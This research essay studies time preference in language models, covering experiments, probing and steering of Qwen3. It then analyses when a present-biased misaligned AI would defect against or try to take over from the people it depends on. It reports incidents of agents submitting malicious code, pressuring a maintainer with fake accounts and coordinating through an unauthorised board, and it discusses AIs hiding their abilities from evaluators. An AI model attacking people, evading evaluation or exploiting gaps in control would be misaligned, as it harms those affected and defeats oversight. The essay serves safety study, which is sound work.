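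Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a unique separation of preferences from errors. It also assumes exponential discounting, so a researcher looking for preference reversals would have to substitute a hyperbolic or beta-delta function. More importantly, researchers need data from choices where the rival explanations predict different behavior.

### The experiment that is missing

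None of these studies asked a model to rank two dated rewards in advance and then offered it the same choice when the first reward came due. An experiment could do this with the running example, using steps of work instead of days.

The model would start a 50-step job, such as repairing a large program, and an automated grader would award 100 points for finishing it. At step 30, the model could instead end the job and collect 40 points by taking a shortcut that broke a promise to a simulated user.

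At the start, the researchers would describe both options, ask the model to choose, and tell it that this choice would be binding in a randomly selected tenth of runs. A model that preferred the 40 would therefore lose by claiming to prefer the 100. In the other runs, the model would choose again at step 30. The payoffs and the chance of the job ending early would stay the same, so no new information could justify a different choice.

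Two further choices at step 30 would help identify the cause of any reversal. In some runs, the researchers would offer a new distant pair of rewards, with 40 points at step 60 and 100 at step 80. If the model took the immediate 40 but still preferred the 100 in the distant pair, its general patience would not have changed. In other runs, the 100 would arrive only two steps after the 40. A hyperbolic system with k at 0.1 per step would then value the 100 at 83 and wait, whereas a system that responded only to the presence of a shortcut would still take the 40.

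The table sets out the predictions. The view that defection needs no change of preference has two rows because planned defection and defection triggered by a cue would look different.

| Explanation | Binding choice in advance | Same pair at step 30 | New distant pair at step 30 | 100 only two steps after the 40 | Effect of removing memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent discounting | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | More reversals if the system learns from its own survival |
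| Time-consistent and patient | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| No change of preference: planned defection | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 | None |
| No change of preference: a cue | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | None |
| No stable time preference | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Unpredictable |

The row for planned defection is based on an exponential system that discounts by 5% a step, and the row for inconsistent discounting is based on a naive system or one that cannot bind itself. The researchers could test whether a model foresees its reversals by letting it give up a point at the start to remove the shortcut. A sophisticated hyperbolic system would give up as many as 6.7 points, while a naive one would see no reason to give up any.

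To vary memory, the researchers would split the job into several sessions. Some models would receive a full record of earlier sessions, some a record of their progress without their advance choice, and some only the date and the current options. A system that starts every session with the same estimate of its chance of being shut down should reverse mainly when it has no record of having survived. A system that waits only because it tends to repeat its earlier answers should reverse mainly when the record omits them. If a model reversed even with the full record, neither forgetting nor a tendency to repeat earlier answers could explain the change.

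A clearly worse option would help measure lapses. If the model could also end the job at step 30 for 20 points, a model picking at random would choose the 20 as often as the 40, while one planning only a short way ahead would choose only the 40. The researchers would also reword the options, swap their order, and repeat each version many times.

Repetition matters because random errors alone produce reversals. Suppose a model always prefers the 100 but chooses the 40 by mistake 10% of the time. It will choose the 100 in advance and the 40 later in 9% of runs (0.9 × 0.1), and it will make the opposite switch equally often. Only an excess of switches towards the 40 would be evidence of inconsistent discounting, so a study needs to count switches in both directions.

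Rare defections require many runs. Suppose models with a full record take the shortcut 2% of the time and models without one take it 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94)/(0.06 − 0.02)² = 7.84 × 0.076/0.0016 ≈ 372.

About 375 runs per condition would be enough. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs per condition. The runs should also cover many different jobs, because 375 replies to one saved conversation would show only how the model behaves in that conversation.

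A capable model might still recognise the experiment as a test and behave better than it otherwise would, although embedding the choice in ordinary work makes this less likely. The number of runs is manageable. Testing five versions of the choice at step 30 (the original pair, the distant pair, the short wait, the extra option and a harmless shortcut for comparison) under three memory conditions would take about 5,600 runs per model. The eight-model marshmallow experiment averaged more than 10,000 runs per model, but each run required only 20 short replies, while each run here would require 50 steps of real work.

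## Time preference inside a model, and attempts to change it

The experiment just proposed would infer a model's preferences from its choices. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while choosing, and alter them to see whether the choice changes. If altering some internal quantity reliably shifts the model's answers about delay in one direction, those answers are not pure noise.

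The most detailed attempt is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, in which Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They also tested the models' behaviour, and the results show how much an explanation based on the models' internals has to account for.

### Two estimates of the same model's patience

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B the same questionnaire that Claude and Gemini had answered. Each of its 27 items offers one sum today or a larger one after a stated number of days. The answers implied a k of 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, again far below the human figure of 0.013.

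The questionnaire uses fixed sums, so the researchers added a search. For each item, they kept the immediate sum and the delay but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched. If a model is indifferent between S now and L after D days, then

k = (L/S − 1)/D.

The search found an indifference point for Qwen3-4B on 26 of the 27 items. The median k was 0.018, higher than the human figure. The mean was 0.076 and the highest was 0.657. On the day the AI in the running example could defect, the 100 would be worth about 95 with the questionnaire's k, 74 with the search's median and 39.7 with its mean. With the mean, the AI would take the 40, because the 100 would be worth slightly less.

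Reasoning in writing before answering reduced the number of items with an indifference point from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. The number fell for Qwen3-4B because the model often chose the immediate sum whatever the alternative. It took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to play a heroin user in treatment, reasoning made it very patient. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, and once waited 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately, calling this impulse control. That patience seems to come from the role, since reasoning barely changed the model's typical k without the role.

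Rios-Sialer and colleagues also see a sign of incoherence in the fact that one dollar could reverse a choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. However, the models always gave their most likely answer, so even a consistent preference would have switched at some amount. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of incoherence, because it supported taking the $47 both times in nearly the same words, even when the model chose to wait.

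### Payments that cannot arrive in time

In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. In most prompts, they told the model to pick whichever option brought the greatest benefit within a stated period. If the period is one, two or five years, the larger sum arrives too late to count.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose internals the researchers later examined, chose the late payment 47–53% of the time. This near-even split came from the order of the options. The model nearly always took whichever came first, so swapping them changed its choice in at least 94% of cases. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

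Several frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a crude rule of taking the earlier sum whenever the period is under ten years. But the larger sum always arrived at exactly ten years, so careful reasoning would have produced the same answers. The smaller Claude models began to follow the order of the options when the period was 20 or 50 years, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut. Varying the date of the larger payment would help show whether the models were reasoning or applying the rule.

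Respecting a deadline is also a different ability from having a stable preference. When the prompt gave no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment 96% of the time, and the order of the options made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 handled deadlines well, but without one it chose the ten-year payment every time that option was listed second and only 23% of the time when it was listed first.

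### Finding where the model represents time

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, with 2,560 activations per token at each layer.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one fact from these numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues fed the model pairs of short-term and long-term answers that contained no explicit time words, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" and "culture-building and capability development". A probe at layer 26 distinguished the two kinds in 99.2% of cases outside its training data. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

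The probe was already about 80% accurate at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, so much of its accuracy must come from the words themselves. The researchers also supplied the answers it classified. Its success shows that the model distinguishes short-term from long-term answers, but not which it prefers.

Activation patching tests which parts of a model affect its choice. Researchers take two prompts that lead to different choices, copy the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and see how far the choice moves. In one pair, a prompt with an eight-month limit led the model to choose $20,000, and the same prompt without the limit led it to choose $500,000. If "score" means how strongly the model favours the earlier sum, the effect of copying a component is

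recovery = (patched score − second score)/(first score − second score).

For example, if the first run scores 4, the second scores −4, and copying one component raises the second to −2, the recovery is 0.25. The researchers also did the reverse, disrupting the first run with activations from the second.

Across 71 pairs, the most important component was attention in layer 24, which carries information from one token to another. Disrupting it removed about 56% of the difference between the two runs. The next most important were attention in layer 21 and components in layers 31 and 35 that process each token separately. Combining several methods, Rios-Sialer and colleagues place time preference in layers 17 to 35, which is just over half the model, so the location is not very precise. A probe on layers 19 to 31 could also tell whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors, with about 95% accuracy,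 so the region does not deal only with time.

Most of the patching evidence concerns stated periods. Both prompts stated a period in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in only 10. In those 10 pairs, attention in layers 21 and 22 had the clearest effect, and the later components had little. The study is therefore better evidence of how a stated period affects the decision than of how the model weighs a wait when no period is stated.

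The model's activations represented the stated periods in order, from seconds to centuries. At the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply, attention converted this graded scale into a preference for one of the two options.

### Adding a direction to the activations

If a direction in a model's activations represents long-term thinking, adding it while the model runs should produce more long-term answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a method for doing this. One of its target behaviours was "myopic reward", meaning caring only about immediate reward, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still tests on it. The suggestion by Rios-Sialer and colleagues that they were the first to steer a model's attitude to time is therefore not quite right.

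Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the direction by subtracting the average activations for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones. They scaled the result to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it at a single layer. At layer 22 and strength 50, this raised the relative odds of the long-term answer, averaged per token, by a factor of about 3.4 (e^1.22) over 20 test questions. In response to a question about helping a team through a major challenge, the steered model gave advice about resilience and shared purpose, or about immediate communication and deadlines when the direction was reversed. At strength 60, the output became incoherent.

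The method worked best in layers 19 to 22 and had much less effect at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. The model's answer may be largely fixed by layer 26, which would make the preference easy to detect there but hard to change.

### From long-term answers to money choices

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Michal Mráz and Justin Shenk steered the larger Qwen3-32B and offered it rewards of different sizes at different delays, which none of those other steering tests did. They learned a direction from 400 questions with short-term and long-term answers, such as whether a roadmap should consider the next 30 days or the next 10 years. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered the requests for advice about money described earlier.

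| Direction added at layer 40 | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate one | Share of answers that favoured waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Long-term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The multiples are averages over delays from one hour to ten years. Most of the change came at long delays. At ten years, the delayed sum had to be over 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering for the model to recommend waiting. A change in the discount rate would produce this pattern, because a higher rate hardly affects the value of a reward an hour away but greatly reduces the value of one years away. If steering had only made the model more likely to recommend the immediate sum, the required multiple should have risen by a similar proportion at every delay.

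Mráz and Shenk also added random directions of the same size. These had smaller effects with no consistent pattern, so disturbance alone did not explain the result. The strongest additions were still large, at roughly a third to two thirds the size of the model's usual activations. The direction may also represent something other than time, because the long-term answers tended to be more abstract and the short-term ones more urgent. The researchers did not compare steering with a plain instruction to think long-term, which Mazyaki and colleagues had found could transform some models' answers.

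A direction that changes a model's behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied steering on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Directions learned from differently worded prompts differed from one another but worked about equally well. Braun also notes that steering that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual questions.

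### Patience and appetite for risk

The internal quantity may not be specific to time. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, used a probe to find a direction that ordered several models' choices between gambles from cautious to risk-seeking. Steering the models towards risk-seeking lowered their implied discount rates, and steering towards caution raised those rates. The same steering only weakly affected how the models divided money with another player.

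People usually show the opposite relationship, with more cautious people tending to be more patient. In a talk with the same title, Leng (2026) suggested that models link risk and patience differently than people do.

Doubt about payment could explain the link between caution and impatience. Suppose a model assumes a 10% chance that 100 promised in twenty days will never arrive. A risk-neutral agent would value the promise the same as receiving 90 for certain. A cautious agent that values money by its square root would value it the same as receiving 81 for certain, since 0.9 × √100 = √81. The cautious agent looks more impatient, although neither agent minds waiting. Researchers could test this explanation by steering models along the risk direction while varying how certain the prompt makes the later payment. If the effect on patience shrank as payment became more certain, the discount rate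 would partly reflect the models' attitude to risk.

### What an internal test for reversal would measure

The steering results are good evidence that models' choices between sooner and later rewards are not pure noise, at least in the Qwen3 models. Steering along a direction learned from questions about plans and priorities shifted choices about money, and the shift depended on the delay. But steering could produce the same results by moving a model between two characters, a hasty adviser and a far-sighted one, so the results do not establish that the model has a settled preference of its own.

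The experiments also provide little evidence about long tasks, because the models made each choice in a single reply. Mráz and Shenk's closest test was a benchmark in which Qwen3-32B planned trips of several days. Moderate long-term steering improved the plans' common sense, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering made it worse. But the model wrote each plan in a single reply, so the benchmark didn't test whether it would abandon a plan partway through.

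No one tested whether a model's choice between two rewards with fixed dates changed as the earlier date approached. In both the money questions and the marshmallow test, the smaller reward was always available immediately.

A test for reversal would keep the two dates fixed and track how strongly the system favours the larger reward as time passes. A convenient measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the value of the 100 to the value of the 40. It is positive when the system favours waiting and negative when it favours defection. The table gives this measure for four of the systems described earlier.

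| System | 30 days before | 10 days before | 1 day before | On the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.45, δ = 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Exponential, 3% a day | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Exponential, 5% a day | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

To estimate this measure, researchers would need a probe trained on the model's choices between many other pairs of dated rewards. They would also need to read the activations at a comparable point each time, such as just before a reply. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the direction representing a stated period could flip from one part of a prompt to another, so researchers who applied the probe at different positions might see a reversal that had not happened.

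A fall in the measure would not prove that the change in valuation caused the defection. To test that, researchers could restore the measure to its earlier level on the day of the choice, without changing the model's information about the date, and see whether the model went back to waiting for the 100. They could use random changes of the same size as a control. If the model took the 40 while the measure still clearly favoured the 100, a cue or a lapse would be a more likely cause than inconsistent discounting.

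## What inconsistent discounting would mean for an AI that still needs people

A misaligned AI that depends on people would harm itself by attacking them. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this argument for the extreme case of an AI that kills everyone. People run and repair the grid that powers data centres. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could try to acquire these skills first, but it would have to practise to be sure of them, and people would notice an AI making chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. An AI with long-term goals should therefore delay any attack while it still depends on people.

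One reader objected that the post overlooks ways around these difficulties. For example, existing chips would keep working for years, so an AI might only need to be confident that it could learn to replace them in time. The argument is also less reassuring about attacks that leave people alive. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the researcher Ajeya Cotra edits, points out that AI systems might control the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

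Estimates of how long AI will depend on people differ widely. In a debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of fifty years, citing the cost of repairing robots and the difficulty of matching human hands.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models how much an AI must depend on people for a deal to satisfy both sides. Suppose an AI could produce 80% as much without people as with them. If it doesn't care about people, it will give up at most 20% of its resources to keep their help. If people need more than that to be as well off as they were before AI, no deal can satisfy both sides. Once the AI needs nothing from people, their only leverage is the damage they can do to it, which Mohseni expects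 to shrink relative to what the AI can produce.

### How present bias undermines restraint

Suppose an AI has a β of 0.7 and no other discounting, and it would lose 100 units of value later if it defected, for instance because people would cut off its supplies. When it considers defecting next month, it reduces both the gain and the loss by 30%, so it rejects any defection that would gain it less than 100. When the chance arrives, the gain counts in full but the loss still counts as 70, so the AI will defect for any immediate gain above 70.

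If defecting would gain the AI 80, it values that gain at 56 in advance and holding back at 70, so it decides to hold back. When the opportunity arrives, it values the gain at the full 80 and defects. The AI could sincerely endorse the argument for restraint, and follow it for years if no opportunity offered a gain of more than 70.

A bias of this size matters only when the immediate gain is fairly close to the later loss. An AI that stood to lose a million would still refuse any immediate gain below 700,000. But the expected loss is smaller when people are unlikely to catch the AI. With a 10% chance of losing 100, the AI would plan to refuse any gain below 10, but when the gain became available, it would take anything above 7.

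Under hyperbolic discounting, the timing of the loss matters too. Suppose k is 0.1 per day and an AI that attacked would lose 100 when its chips wore out five years later. A year before the chance to attack, the AI would not consider an attack worthwhile for any gain below 17. On the day, it would attack for any gain above about 0.5. If the same loss came from a power failure three days after the attack, it would be a far better deterrent, because the AI would count it as 77 on the day. The AI would therefore have more reason to protect the electricity grid than the chip factories, even though the factories are harder to replace.

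Present bias also weakens the leverage people have in Mohseni's model, which leaves out time preference. To an AI with a β of 0.7, losing 20% of its future output matters only as much as losing 14% now. It might therefore turn against people while it still needed them, leaving both sides worse off.

A recent incident shows a model acting against its own stated judgement. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with access to the open internet when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

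The researchers compared an answer with an action rather than an early choice with a late one, so they did not test for inconsistent discounting, although the result looks like an AI that endorses restraint and then defects. Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, which could explain the attacks without any inconsistency in how it discounts the future.

### Two hundred opportunities

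An AI in wide use could have many chances to defect. If it has an independent 1% chance of defecting at each of 200 opportunities, the probability that it defects at least once is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

Opportunities are independent if what happens at one does not change the odds at the next. This is a reasonable assumption for noise, such as the randomness in a language model's word choices, but not for a stable preference. An AI with a β of 0.7 that can gain 80 now and lose 100 later will take the 80 every time, and so will all its copies. If the gain is 60, they will all refuse every time. With a stable preference, a 1% risk would reflect our uncertainty about which preference the AI has, and 200 identical offers would carry the same total risk as one.

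| Source of the 1% average risk | Chance of at least one defection in 200 identical opportunities |
|---|---|
| Every model has a 1% chance of error each time | 87% |
| One model in ten has a 10% chance each time, and the others never defect | 10% |
| One model in a hundred always defects, and the others never do | 1% |

All three cases average two defections per model. In the last, a model defects either 200 times or not at all, so the chance of any defection is lowest but the worst outcome is far worse.

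Even with a stable preference, the AI can have the same 87% chance of defecting at least once in 200 opportunities if the opportunities vary in size. This would happen if one opportunity in a hundred, at random, offered more than 70. Copies that received the same offer would still act alike.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute ran the same challenge 122 times across several models, and that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. If every model had shared one fixed response, this would have happened in either none of the runs or all 122. The mixed result could reflect noise, differences between the models, or both.

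Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found four incidents that the company already knew about, and no others as severe. Four divided by 9.2 million is not a sound estimate of the risk per opportunity, since most of those sessions may have offered no comparable chance to do harm. All four incidents occurred in the same unusual situation, during tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

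Agents can also influence one another. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. When agents can exchange messages, one defection may make others more likely, so treating each agent as an independent 1% risk would be misleading.

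A long period of dependence is also less reassuring if AI systems have many opportunities to defect. Suppose they encounter 200 serious opportunities a year and have a 0.01% chance of defecting at each, purely through noise. The chance of at least one defection is 18% over the ten years in Cotra's forecast and 63% over the fifty in Lee's. The error rate would not stay constant, because developers would replace the models many times in that period. But a longer dependence would still give AI systems more opportunities to defect, even if they had good reasons for restraint throughout.

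### Would hasty attempts give warning?

Impatience could make a misaligned AI easier to stop. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that premature attacks are extremely likely if AI is as hostile as pessimists assume, mainly because some systems will be overconfident.

If systems also vary in patience, the least patient one will defect first. For example, a hundred systems might have values of β spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Each would lose 100 later by defecting, and the immediate gain on offer slowly rises. The least patient system would defect when the gain reached about 50, but a typical one would wait until it passed 75. People would then have a warning while most of the systems were still cooperating. A hundred copies of one system would give no such warning, because they would all defect at the same point.

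An AI that foresees its own impatience may act even sooner than one that doesn't. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) describes someone who can see one film in the next four weeks. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With a β of 0.5, any later film counts for half its value. A naive person plans to see the last film but gives in and sees the third, because the 13 a week later counts as only 6.5. A sophisticated person knows they would give in in week three, so in week two they would take the 5, because the future 8 counts as only 4. In week one they foresee that too, and they see the worst film immediately because the future 5 counts as only 2.5. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to wait for better odds, but expected its later self to give in, might attack when its odds were at their worst.

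In week one, that person would gladly bind themselves to see the last film, because they value it at 6.5 and that week's film at 3. A sophisticated AI may similarly welcome constraints that remove its chance to defect, though it could also bind itself to wait for a better moment to attack.

If an impulsive AI tries to defect, it might also reveal abilities that tests miss. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI, even an aligned one, has a reason to hide its abilities during evaluations.

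The July incident was a useful warning. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour of discovery. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted, and the institute has since improved its security and monitoring. Other early attempts may be harder to contain, and the days-long hack of Hugging Face shows that agents far from capable of taking over the world can reach another organisation's systems. An AI that fails to seize power could still damage a hospital network or release dangerous software.

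The first attempt might not be weak, either. *Can the AI afford to wait?* distinguishes between an AI understanding that a takeover would serve its goals and being confident that an attempt would succeed. An AI could reach one long before the other. If it became very capable before it recognised that a takeover would serve its goals, even a hasty attempt might be formidable.

### Paying for cooperation

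Small payments might persuade a misaligned AI to cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of

1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never exceeds 1, so controlling the universe is worth barely more to the AI than having a few hundred dollars. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It will cooperate for x dollars if

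0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If people could pay only after five years, they would have to offer about $633.

Present bias could make the deferred offer useless. Suppose the AI has a β of 0.7 and, instead of a long rebellion, has a 50% chance of stealing an enormous sum immediately. If it sees a 51% chance of receiving a deferred payment, the most that payment could be worth to it is 0.51 × 0.7, or about 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 from attempting the theft. No deferred sum would be large enough unless the AI was more than 71% sure of receiving it. An immediate payment of $394 would still be enough. If the rebellion took years to pay off, β would reduce the value of rebelling and of the deferred payment by the same proportion, so present bias would not affect the choice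 between them.

Present bias is a problem for work that people can't evaluate quickly, such as research on how to align more powerful systems. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying for such work later, once people can judge it, but an AI with present bias would undervalue that payment. The essay also suggests auditing a sample of the work in depth and having a different AI criticise it in a debate. These methods may suit a present-biased AI better if they let people pay sooner.

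Delayed payments also require more trust. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and people often make fake offers to models. An AI might also doubt that anyone will honour an old promise after society has changed radically. A long record of prompt payment would ease these doubts. However, the same preference for prompt payment would make the AI easier to bribe. *Risk-Averse AIs* predicts that AI systems will trust their developers' offers more than those of outsiders, but an outsider who pays immediately needs less trust.

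Payments must also reach whichever copy of the model makes the decision. The essay recommends paying every running copy, in case each cares only about its own income. Such a copy would not value money that arrived after its session ended, however patient it was during the session.

Promises by the AI have a related weakness. In Mohseni's model, people may halt the development of a more powerful AI because they expect it to impose worse terms later. A binding promise from the AI could leave both sides better off, but it has to hold even if the AI later becomes able to outwit its enforcers. Mohseni therefore advises people to set up such commitments while they still have leverage. Present bias is another reason to act early, because the AI in the earlier example would prefer to be unable to take the 80 well before the temptation arises, but would refuse to be bound on the day.

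### Delays, prompt rewards and tests at the moment of choice

A delay between a decision and its effect takes away the immediate gain. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that when neither the rewards nor the costs of an action are immediate, a present-biased person chooses as a time-consistent one would. If an AI's requests to transfer money took effect only after a waiting period, then when deciding whether to make a request, it would value a gain of 80 at 56 and the later loss at 70, so it would hold back. The waiting period must be longer than whatever the AI treats as the present, which developers would have to find out by experiment. The hyperbolic system choosing between 40 and 100 would cooperate if the 40 arrived just over two days after its decision and the 100 kept its original date.

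A delay does little to deter a time-consistent AI that plans to defect, because it can make its request earlier. A delay would also fail if opportunity triggered the request, for instance if the AI asked for the money whenever it saw a password, regardless of when the money would arrive. Random errors would be as common as before. In all these cases, a delay helps only if someone uses it to check and cancel requests. Requiring a second confirmation would also help with random errors. If errors are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of two in a row is 0.01%, and the risk of at least one mistaken request over 200 opportunities falls from 87% to 2%.

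Rewarding honest work promptly increases the immediate value of cooperating. The AI with a β of 0.7 already values the later loss at 70, so adding an immediate reward worth 30 would prevent every defection that it would have rejected in advance. A later reward would have to be worth about 43 to have the same effect. Neither reward would prevent random errors or counteract a cue strong enough to override the AI's other preferences. Rewarding work promptly also requires checking it quickly, which could teach an AI to produce work that only looks honest.

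Testing a present-biased AI in advance makes it seem more patient than it is, and testing it at the moment of choice avoids this problem. The AI in the example would turn down a future gain of 80 in every interview. To find the smallest gain it would actually accept, researchers would have to offer gains that it could take immediately and believed were real. If its preference is stable, a few offers of different sizes would be enough, and the result would apply to every copy in the same situation.

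A few tests would probably miss rare random errors. Researchers would need 299 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs 1% of the time. If a cue triggers the defection, even thousands of trials could miss it unless they included that cue. If a model misbehaves in a test after reasoning that its surroundings are simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss the misbehavior on that basis, since the model's reasons for believing this may be invalid.

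If the cause is opportunity or noise, the most reliable remedy is to give the AI fewer chances to do harm. With a 1% risk at each opportunity, reducing opportunities from 200 to 20 would lower the overall risk from 87% to 18%. Limiting what the AI can gain from any single action would reduce the damage from each random error, though not the number of errors. It would also stop the present-biased AI from defecting if the limit was below 70 and the later loss stayed at 100.
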